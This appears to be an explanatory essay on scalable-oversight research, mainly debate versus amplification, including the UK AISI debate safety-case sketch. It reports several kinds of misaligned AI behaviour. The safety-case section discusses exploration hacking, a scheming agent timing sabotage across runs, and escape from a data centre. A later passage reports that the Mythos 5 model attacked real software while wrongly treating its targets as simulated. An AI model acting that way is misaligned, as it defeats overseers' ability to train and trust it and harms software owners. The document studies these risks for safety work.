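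A reader asked Leike whether obfuscated arguments had turned researchers away from debate and amplification. Leike replied that he had never had good reason to expect either method, or recursive reward modelling, to work indefinitely. He didn't expect obfuscated arguments to get in the way of alignment research for a while. He guessed that little work on these methods had appeared because language models weren't yet good enough for much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried to go further in the early days of GPT-4.

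Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, agreed that obfuscated arguments hadn't been a major factor in most people's choice of research. He also thought that decomposition was a core part of the default approach at all the leading companies, and that his mistake had been to work on it too early, with GPT-3. If he was right, the companies were still using amplification's central idea under other names and had not rejected it in favour of debate.

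He did see a difference between his approach and Leike's. The case for amplification depends on whether HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would give good answers, while the case for recursive reward modelling depends on whether a person with a capable assistant can catch an equally capable model that tries to deceive them. Debate depends on much the same ability, so in this respect OpenAI had moved closer to debate without adopting it.

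### Critics, provers and code reviewers

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described two experiments from his time at OpenAI. In the first, people inserted a bug into ChatGPT's answer to a coding question and described it. A critic model then learned from human feedback to point out flaws helpfully. It missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, and Leike estimated that getting the same improvement from pre-training would have taken roughly 30 times more computation. However, the bugs in this test were the same kind the critic had trained on.

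A harder test measured whether the critic helped people decide if a model's code worked, without running the code. People did better on average with the critic, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". So the experiment gave good evidence that a model can find planted bugs, but hardly any evidence that its help makes people better at judging code.

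The second experiment was a prover-verifier game played by three models on school mathematics problems. An honest prover tried to solve each problem correctly and convince a small verifier, while a sneaky prover tried to convince the same verifier of a wrong solution. The verifier learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the honest prover's solutions. When the team instead rewarded a model only for being correct, people became less accurate at judging its work.

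However, the honest prover solved far fewer problems than the same model could have with ordinary training. Leike thought the team should have let the model think privately first and then write a solution for the verifier, instead of having it do both in one text.

Leike said prover-verifier games differ from debate because the provers never respond to each other and each always has the same role, while a debater may have to argue for either side. Someone who uses the finished model sees one solution and no objections to it. The sneaky prover is used only during training, to train the verifier to recognize misleading solutions.

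By late 2025, OpenAI was using critique in its everyday work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated code review as a check on code whose author should not be assumed trustworthy, to be used alongside other checks such as monitoring a model's reasoning, actions and internal activations. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the model reviewed every change proposed to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines.

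Developers' reactions show whether the reviewer's comments seemed useful, but not whether the reviewer missed a serious bug, since a missed bug gets no comment. The reviewer and the model that writes the code are also both part of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. In a debate, a copy of a model is an evenly matched opponent, but it may miss the same errors.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda that year and no named successor to the Superalignment team. The company was using model-written critiques on a large scale without a published plan for whether they should lead to debate, amplification or neither.

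### How Google DeepMind built towards debate

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, where he led the scalable alignment team. In July 2022, Filan asked him in *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* what had happened to debate. Irving said he was still working on it and "building up towards it". His team had not yet built a system that could hold long, multi-round debates, so he considered most questions about whether debate would work still open.

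He described two projects as pieces of the eventual system. One was GopherCite, a model that searches the web, answers a question and supports its answer with an exact quotation. A person then judges whether the answer is plausible and whether the quotation supports it. Every debate has to end in something the judge can check. Few useful facts are known to everyone, so quotations give debaters many more checkable claims to end on.

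People judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. Filan objected that this kind of training rewards a model for finding convincing evidence for whatever it has already said. Irving replied that a single quotation was never supposed to be enough, and that an opponent would eventually respond with other quotations. GopherCite had no such opponent, and Irving had no estimate of how many supported answers were false.

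The other project was red teaming, in which one model tries to make another misbehave. The attacking model wrote about a million questions, the target answered them, and a classifier flagged answers that looked offensive or otherwise bad so that people could review them. The team also trained the attacker to cause more failures. Irving saw this as a first, "very primitive" example of the self-play in debate. Only the attacker learned, so neither side had to adapt to an opponent that kept improving.

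By this time Irving thought the 2018 design was wrong to have two machines debate while the human judge stayed silent until the verdict, because people need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. He expected debaters to learn to invite this, since an honest debater who asks the judge's opinion halfway through may discover a misunderstanding in time to correct it. Filan worried that knowing more about the judge would also help a debater manipulate them. Irving answered that he wouldn't feel safe with a method that worked only because a malicious debater didn't understand people well enough.

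Irving had also learned from work on summaries that few tasks are self-contained. A good summary may explain jargon or convert a price into another currency, which takes information that isn't in the article. He concluded that debaters should be able to look things up. Tasks that depend on outside information are also a difficulty for amplification, which needs each piece of a task to make sense on its own, but Irving didn't make that comparison. He was explaining how to get debate working, and he had set out his reasons for leaning towards it three years earlier, at OpenAI.

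### DeepMind after 2022

DeepMind then did more to develop debate itself. Its researchers worked with Irving on the theory of doubly-efficient debate in 2023, tested debate with weak judges in 2024, and trained a version of Gemini against a critic in 2026. Arb Research lists an "amplified oversight" team at the company in 2025. The term covers any use of AI to help people supervise AI, including debate, and despite its name this is not a team for iterated amplification.

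Google DeepMind's agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), discusses debate. DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* lists iterated amplification as untested on realistic tasks, not as a method that researchers had tried and found worse.

Of the three companies, DeepMind has come closest to choosing debate. It has worked on the theory of debate, tested it and used it in training. In its 2026 experiment, a critic made one short objection to a solver's mathematics solution and gained when the solver lost. This doesn't show that DeepMind relies on debate to supervise the models it releases.

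### Anthropic's version of debate

In December 2023, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic described human-moderated debate between two AI systems as his group's main agenda. His *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) traced it to the paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, and to related work by Amanda Askell, Barnes and Hubinger.

Bowman wanted answers that people could rely on, even if many debates settled nothing. A judge who thinks Alice argued much better than Bob may still call the question 50–50 if Alice's case is incomplete. Alice's reward depends on how confident the judge is in her answer, so she gains very little by arguing slightly better than Bob.

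Anthropic's progress update from that autumn describes the other changes. The debaters and the judge work out their own norms during training instead of following fixed rules. The judge trains extensively on questions with known answers. Most importantly, the judge evaluates the whole argument in one continuous dialogue. In some earlier versions, the debate followed a single disputed claim down a tree. The researchers expected this change to make debates less brittle, and accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others might be impossible.

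This is a large concession, because the judge has to follow the entire argument, while the original proposal was supposed to let the judge read only a single branch. Bowman said that his approach fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The original proposal does aim to handle such cases, but he thought researchers had to solve more theoretical problems before anyone could build it.

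In return, the judge gets some protection from obfuscated arguments, since nobody has to accept a long argument just because the opponent couldn't find the flaw. But Barnes and Christiano had found that honest arguments can be just as long, so a judge who leaves all such debates undecided will pass over many true answers along with the false ones.

Someone in Bowman's audience asked why he didn't copy peer review, in which nobody has to argue for a claim they don't believe. He replied that peer review works because we can usually assume that authors believe what they write. With an AI system, he thought, we're closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. This is a good reason to want a second system that looks for faults, but it doesn't favor debate over amplification, in which a person could also ask an independent copy to look for them. Bowman compared debate with consultancy,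 and Anthropic's update compared it with judges who saw no arguments, but neither comparison included amplification.

Anthropic's models also limited what the researchers could test. In earlier attempts, debaters had ignored what their opponents said and become incoherent over several rounds. So in the 2023 experiments, each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's and tried to anticipate the obvious objections. The researchers pointed out that this makes debate a game of imperfect information, like poker. Irving had liked debate partly because both players could see everything, as in Go, and training methods work better for games of that kind.

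Training made the judge more accurate, but the researchers saw no strong sign that a given judge did better with stronger debaters. They thought Claude 2's limited ability might be the reason. Their next steps included more varied tasks, human judges, and a test in which the debaters were already scheming against their supervisors.

### Feedback from a written constitution

In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, another way of using AI to supervise AI. A model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles, rewrites the answers and trains on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences provide the reward for further training.

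Constitutional AI has little to do with the choice between debate and amplification, because it neither splits a hard question into easier ones nor rewards an opponent for exposing mistakes. The evaluating model uses the constitution as its criteria, but it may still miss a subtle error. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic by 2024, mentioned constitutional AI as one of the areas where better oversight would help, because more accurate evaluations give a better training signal. Debate could in principle help the evaluating model, just as it is supposed to help a human judge.

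Arb Research lists more than a dozen safety teams at Anthropic in 2025. Leike led one on scalable alignment, and Bowman led one on evaluating models' alignment. Hubinger, who in 2020 had wanted to use debate as an aid to amplification, led a team that stress-tested the company's alignment methods. Leike's group has studied how to align an automated alignment researcher and how well models generalise from weak supervision. This programme is much like the one he ran at OpenAI. Arb Research used public information and spent only about two hours on each entry, so its list is a more reliable guide to what Anthropic was working on than to what it had dropped.

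### Is a single critique a debate?

Irving defined debate very broadly to Filan, to cover any method in which models criticise their own work. He was fairly confident that developers would end up with such models, and less confident about the rest of the design. On this definition he was right and debate has done very well, since OpenAI's code reviewer and Anthropic's constitutional AI both count as debate.

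But recursive reward modelling qualifies too, and so does amplification whenever a person asks a copy of the model to look for mistakes. The broad definition of amplification that Leike mentioned covers any training in which AI assistance improves human feedback, so under the broad definitions the labs pursued both methods. Comparing the two must therefore rely on the features that made debate different in 2018, which were an opponent with something to gain, a chance to answer objections, and a dispute that narrows until a person can check the point at issue.

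| Work | Do the two sides have opposing rewards? | Can one side answer the other? | Does the dispute narrow over several levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's red teaming, 2022 | Only the attacker trains | No | No |
| Anthropic's debates, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's code critics, by 2024 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's prover-verifier games, by 2024 | Partly | No | No |
| DeepMind's mathematics critics, 2026 | Yes | In some tests | No |

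The prover-verifier games get a "partly" because the provers have opposite aims but never compete directly over the same solution. No row has a "yes" in the last column, which covers the feature that lets a judge settle a question by looking at a tiny part of the argument. The companies have good evidence that models can find mistakes, and two of them have rewarded models for winning an argument, but neither result tests whether a long dispute ends at the right fact.

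Irving's definition makes more sense as a description of a research programme. He had planned since at least 2019 to begin with one or two steps and add more as models improved. If longer debates come to work, single critiques will have been the first stage of that plan. Otherwise, critique will have succeeded as a simpler method, useful because of something that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling share.

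### Two researchers who changed places

Debate began at OpenAI, and recursive reward modelling began at DeepMind. Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Leike moved the other way. By 2022 DeepMind had a team building towards debate, and OpenAI's main direction was recursive reward modelling. Neither company attributed its choice to a hire, so the two men's influence is an inference, but the exchange is hard to explain if each company had compared the methods and picked the better one. Christiano had also left OpenAI, and Barnes had stopped working on debate, so few of the people who had developed debate and iterated amplification at OpenAI were left to argue for them.

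Anthropic's interest wasn't independent of OpenAI's either. Amodei, its chief executive, had co-written the founding papers on both debate and amplification. Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, had written with Irving about testing debate with people. In its update, Anthropic thanked Irving and Leike, who then worked for its competitors, for their help. The three companies' interest in debate is therefore much weaker evidence in its favour than three independent judgments would be.

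Researchers don't always keep the same method when they change jobs. Maja Trębacz was a co-first author of the GopherCite paper at DeepMind, and Samuel Arnesen trained models to debate themselves in Julian Michael's project. At OpenAI they worked together on code review, where even a single round of criticism is useful. The method researchers use after a move may depend less on their preferences than on what current models can do.

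Some of the interest in debate outlasted the people who brought it. DeepMind continued after Irving left for the UK government's AI Security Institute, and ran its most ambitious training experiment about two years later. Bowman's group at New York University continued after its first experiments, in 2022, found no benefit. Because these researchers kept going after seeing their own results, their persistence is better evidence for debate than the number of companies that tried it, though it doesn't show how amplification would have done if researchers had persisted with it too. When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, amplification lost its best-known advocate at a large AI company, while debate still had Irving at DeepMind.

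## Why did the UK AI Security Institute build a safety case on debate?

After leaving DeepMind, Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's research body for risks from advanced AI. Its Alignment Team chose debate for its first safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving (2025), describe what a developer would have to show about a model trained by debate, and which parts nobody can yet support.

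In May 2025, UK AISI said it wanted to start with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. It also said honesty is easier to define than most other goals. Writing a safety case would split the work into separate problems that specialists in fields such as complexity theory could take on without first learning the whole subject.

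These are reasons to write a safety case about honesty, but they apply to other oversight methods as well as debate. In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, team member Jacob Pfau said he hoped that someone could substitute a different oversight method into the argument and find that the same subproblems mattered. Many of the research questions the institute later published for outside applicants concerned debate, but it warned that this reflected what its teams and collaborators had worked on, not which areas were most important. Irving had worked on debate since 2018, and Brown-Cohen was leading work on a new protocol at Google DeepMind. That experience probably had a lot to do with the choice of debate.

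### A guarantee about where training ends

Pfau placed asymptotic guarantees between testing a model on many examples, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that it obeys a specification on every possible input, which seems too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that training meets a specification if it has enough data, compute and time. Experiments then have to show that a particular training run got close enough for the proof to apply.

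Debate suits such a proof because it is a game, and games have equilibria, where neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. If the debaters answer correctly at every equilibrium, and training has reached one, the model answers correctly. Researchers therefore don't have to work out the model's goals. Even a model with harmful goals would answer correctly, because at equilibrium a wrong answer would earn it less reward.

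Buhl and colleagues list amplification as an alternative to debate but don't compare the two, so the comparison has to rest on how each method trains models. The natural way to argue that amplification is safe is to start with a model that imitates a person, then show round by round that each new team and each distillation stays safe. But small errors can build up over the rounds. Suppose a team needs ten correct subanswers to get a question right, and each distillation adds errors on 0.01% of questions. The error rate could then grow from 0.01% after the first round to 0.11%, 1.1% and 11% after the second, third and fourth.

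With debate, researchers don't have to defend every round of training separately, but depth is still a problem. In prover-estimator debate, where one side offers subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities, the training signal also weakens with every level. Amplification could have a guarantee too, since a model that perfectly imitated its own team at every level would match HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves. A game is therefore a convenient basis for this kind of argument, but not the only possible one.

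### A researcher in a sealed data centre

The sketch describes an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy, the oracle, advises staff but can't run code. Another, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question that doesn't depend on value judgments, such as how to improve a method for making a model forget something. It works for about 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

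Debate continues while the company uses the agent. Debaters argue over whether each action was the right next step, and the model trains on the results at regular intervals. The final paper goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them.

To argue that this arrangement is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
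2. Close to equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Earlier sketches of safety cases for advanced AI relied on the claim that a system was incapable of some harm, or that outside controls would prevent that harm. The institute's debate sketch was the first to rely mainly on theory about training.

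### Has training reached an equilibrium?

For the first claim, the company would need a proof that debaters with realistic amounts of computation can play well, and signs that further training brings little improvement. It would also need a reason to think training hadn't settled on an inferior way of playing. The available evidence is weak because it comes from games small enough to write out in full, and debate is far larger.

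Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward behaviour in training so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might withhold a winning counterargument to keep people from learning about it. If it never uses the argument, its reward levels off and training looks finished.

Developers could test this by freezing Alice, the debater who makes the claims, and continuing to train her opponent, Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the original training found the strong replies. But this test is not very informative if Bob is holding back too, and in the sketch both players are the same model. Developers could also have a trusted model try each task many times and use its best attempts to estimate how much reward a thorough search should find. This works less well when the trusted model is much weaker than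 the model being tested.

Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need new ways of looking inside models, and they call the lack of an exploration guarantee a major gap. They describe the view that exploration hacking is the main threat to reaching equilibrium as "mostly a hunch", and they left its evidence box in the sketch blank.

### Would the answers be true?

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the second claim compares debate with a hypothetical computation called M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges rule on every path through them. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

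M is very close to the tree that amplification is meant to approximate. A safety case for debate therefore needs much the same assumption as one for amplification, that breaking questions down into human judgments leads to the truth. Debate can reach the tree's answers with less work, but it can't make them more accurate.

Those answers could be wrong in at least two ways. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising without being able to prove it step by step, so M could miss the truth. M could also accept a falsehood if a word changes meaning between subclaims, as "the iceberg" did in OpenAI's physics debates. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which catches this trick.

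The second blank evidence box concerns stability. Training only gets close to equilibrium, so debate approximates a slightly altered M, and someone would have to show that small alterations don't change the conclusion. If they would change it, prover-estimator debate is supposed to give no answer. This is safe, but if most research questions were unstable, the company would have an honest agent that rarely answered.

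Human error may be harder to deal with. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but not mistakes that most people share. If most judges misunderstand a statistical test, training will reward the answers they wrongly prefer. Developers can measure such errors in mathematics, where they know the right answers, but people may make different errors in other subjects. The simulated judge could also give different verdicts from the people it simulates, perhaps to help the model it is judging.

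In a reply to a comment on the UK AISI agenda, a team member suggested assuming that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would check whether that many errors could reverse the conclusion and, if so, report uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion follows the majority of 100 judgments, of which up to ten may be wrong. A conclusion supported by 80 judgments would stand, but ten errors could reverse one supported by only 55. This would handle errors that people can't locate, as long as they can estimate how many there are.

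### How much harm can a small error rate do?

A model that answers well in training may do worse on new kinds of questions, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. The third claim relies on continued training to correct either problem. The fourth requires a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad decisions cannot do serious damage.

Together these claims bound the total harm. Let D be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε the error rate that remains at equilibrium. Total harm is then at most on the order of Dk√T + DεT. The first term is the harm done while the model adapts to new conditions, and the second is the harm from errors that training never removes.

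Suppose the model trains after every ten decisions and has a remaining error rate of 1%. Leaving out constant factors, and counting harm in units of D:

| Decisions | Harm while adapting | Harm from remaining errors | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

The average falls and levels off near 1% of D. The company could accept that if a bad decision would waste an afternoon at most, but the bound gives no reassurance if a single decision could be catastrophic.

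Buhl and colleagues consider three ways the agent could do serious damage: false research papers, malicious code and escape from the data centre. They work through only the first. They assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, then ask how many errors the agent would need to sabotage a paper. Suppose a 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 30 errors. If errors occur at random, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

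But a scheming agent wouldn't make its errors at random. A 1% average over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, so the agent could behave perfectly in 67 runs and sabotage the other 33. The UK AISI agenda acknowledges that the worst case is a model that controls when it fails. The company would therefore need a limit on bad actions within each run, which an average from training doesn't provide. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to build on one another, but copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

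Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". In high-stakes settings, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because the first serious error could cause harm before training corrects it.

### Can debaters learn what a judge can check?

Training may fail to produce good debaters even if a judge could recognise the right answer at the end of a good debate. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory largely ignored this problem by studying debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be following. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer against a Responder. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the true answer.

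One example repeats the same question over 1,000 rounds. The Proposer can make a strong argument, which always leads the judge to the right answer, or a weak one, after which the judge follows the Responder's reply. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, the Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, winning, and never having a reason to change. The average is therefore at least 250 wrong answers. If the Responder always disagrees, the average is at most 1.5.

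Even a Responder that always agrees meets a standard goal in game theory, which is to do as well as possible in the worst case. Every Responder loses every round against a Proposer with irrefutable arguments, so all Responders do equally well in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that a debater could have avoided, known as its regret.

Even this change isn't always enough. In another example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can get half of all answers wrong, while two who cooperate make at most one mistake. Some questions are so hard to argue that no Proposer can guarantee winning more than half the time. A Proposer that guesses on the easy questions still meets that guarantee, so its goal gives it no reason to learn the answers.

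Both examples are weaker evidence against training by self-play than they appear from the numbers. Ordinary training rewards a debater for improving on the questions it gets, not for improving its worst case, so if a Responder tried disagreeing, training would soon reinforce the disagreement. This wouldn't happen if the Responder avoided trying, which is exploration hacking again. The better results for cooperation also depend on both debaters aiming to find the truth, and researchers turned to debate because they couldn't assume that.

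The results about mistaken judges are more worrying, because they hold even for cooperative debaters. In one case, they average fewer than nine mistakes with a perfect judge, however many rounds they play, but if the judge gets about 100 verdicts wrong, no strategy can average fewer than 150 mistakes. In some harder cases, each wrong verdict does damage in proportion to the problem's difficulty. If the debaters would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can lead to something like 1,000 mistakes. A learner who saw the true answers, except for 100 false ones, could keep its mistakes much closer to 100.

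These are also worst cases, in problems built to be difficult. But the safety case depends on human errors doing limited damage, and Lechner and colleagues show that a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the model.

Amplification by imitation may have an advantage here because the model sees the answer it should copy, which is closer to ordinary learning than working out the truth from verdicts. But if the team's answer is wrong, the model learns the mistake and takes it into the next round. Lechner and colleagues didn't study amplification, so nobody knows which problem is worse.

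### From the institute to Resolution

When UK AISI posted the sketch online, it said its Alignment Team had hoped to "dramatically scale up" research on debate. Much of the money for outside research came through the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 whose backers include several governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The first round, which covered far more than debate, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

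UK AISI announced the first grantees in February 2026. For a time, it told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect a new round that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

That year Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left to found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Their co-founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to alignment. The partnership is suited to the biggest gap in the safety case, which is whether training will reach the safe equilibria that complexity theorists can show a game has. Learning theorists can study that question. Resolution describes debate as "useless" if practical training can't reach those equilibria.

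Resolution wants to pursue many approaches at once because its founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to succeed. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and raise an initial $100–150 million. Its list of promising areas includes learning theory, game theory and the study of models' personas, which are sets of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour. Under scalable oversight it lists "amplification, debate, scientist AI". Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's proposal for building honest AI. The list doesn't rank these approaches. Some of the work may happen at other organisations.

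Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had left the institute to move back to the United States for family reasons. When the host asked which technique he would bet on, he named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight, without singling out debate. He also said that no current oversight method definitely works at scale. He had leaned towards debate over amplification in 2019, but by 2026 he was running an organisation that was open to both.

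### What the institute does now

Debate remains part of the institute's published plans. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, promises a safety case sketch based on debate, better oversight protocols and work on exploration in training. It also says the team expects to move beyond asymptotic guarantees as it finds promising alternatives.

The alignment work the institute publicised in autumn 2026 was mostly about how existing models behave. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why a model had tried to attack real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The same month,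 the institute published technical guidance on problems in training and evaluating advanced models, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

Recruitment suggests the same. The only alignment vacancy UK AISI listed that month in *Current openings at AI Security Institute* was for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing risks from AI agents. The job described in Built In's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* involves testing models' alignment before release. Vacancies and blog posts show only part of what an organisation is researching, and none of these is a decision against debate. But two of the four people who wrote the safety case sketch, Irving and Pfau, now work at Resolution.
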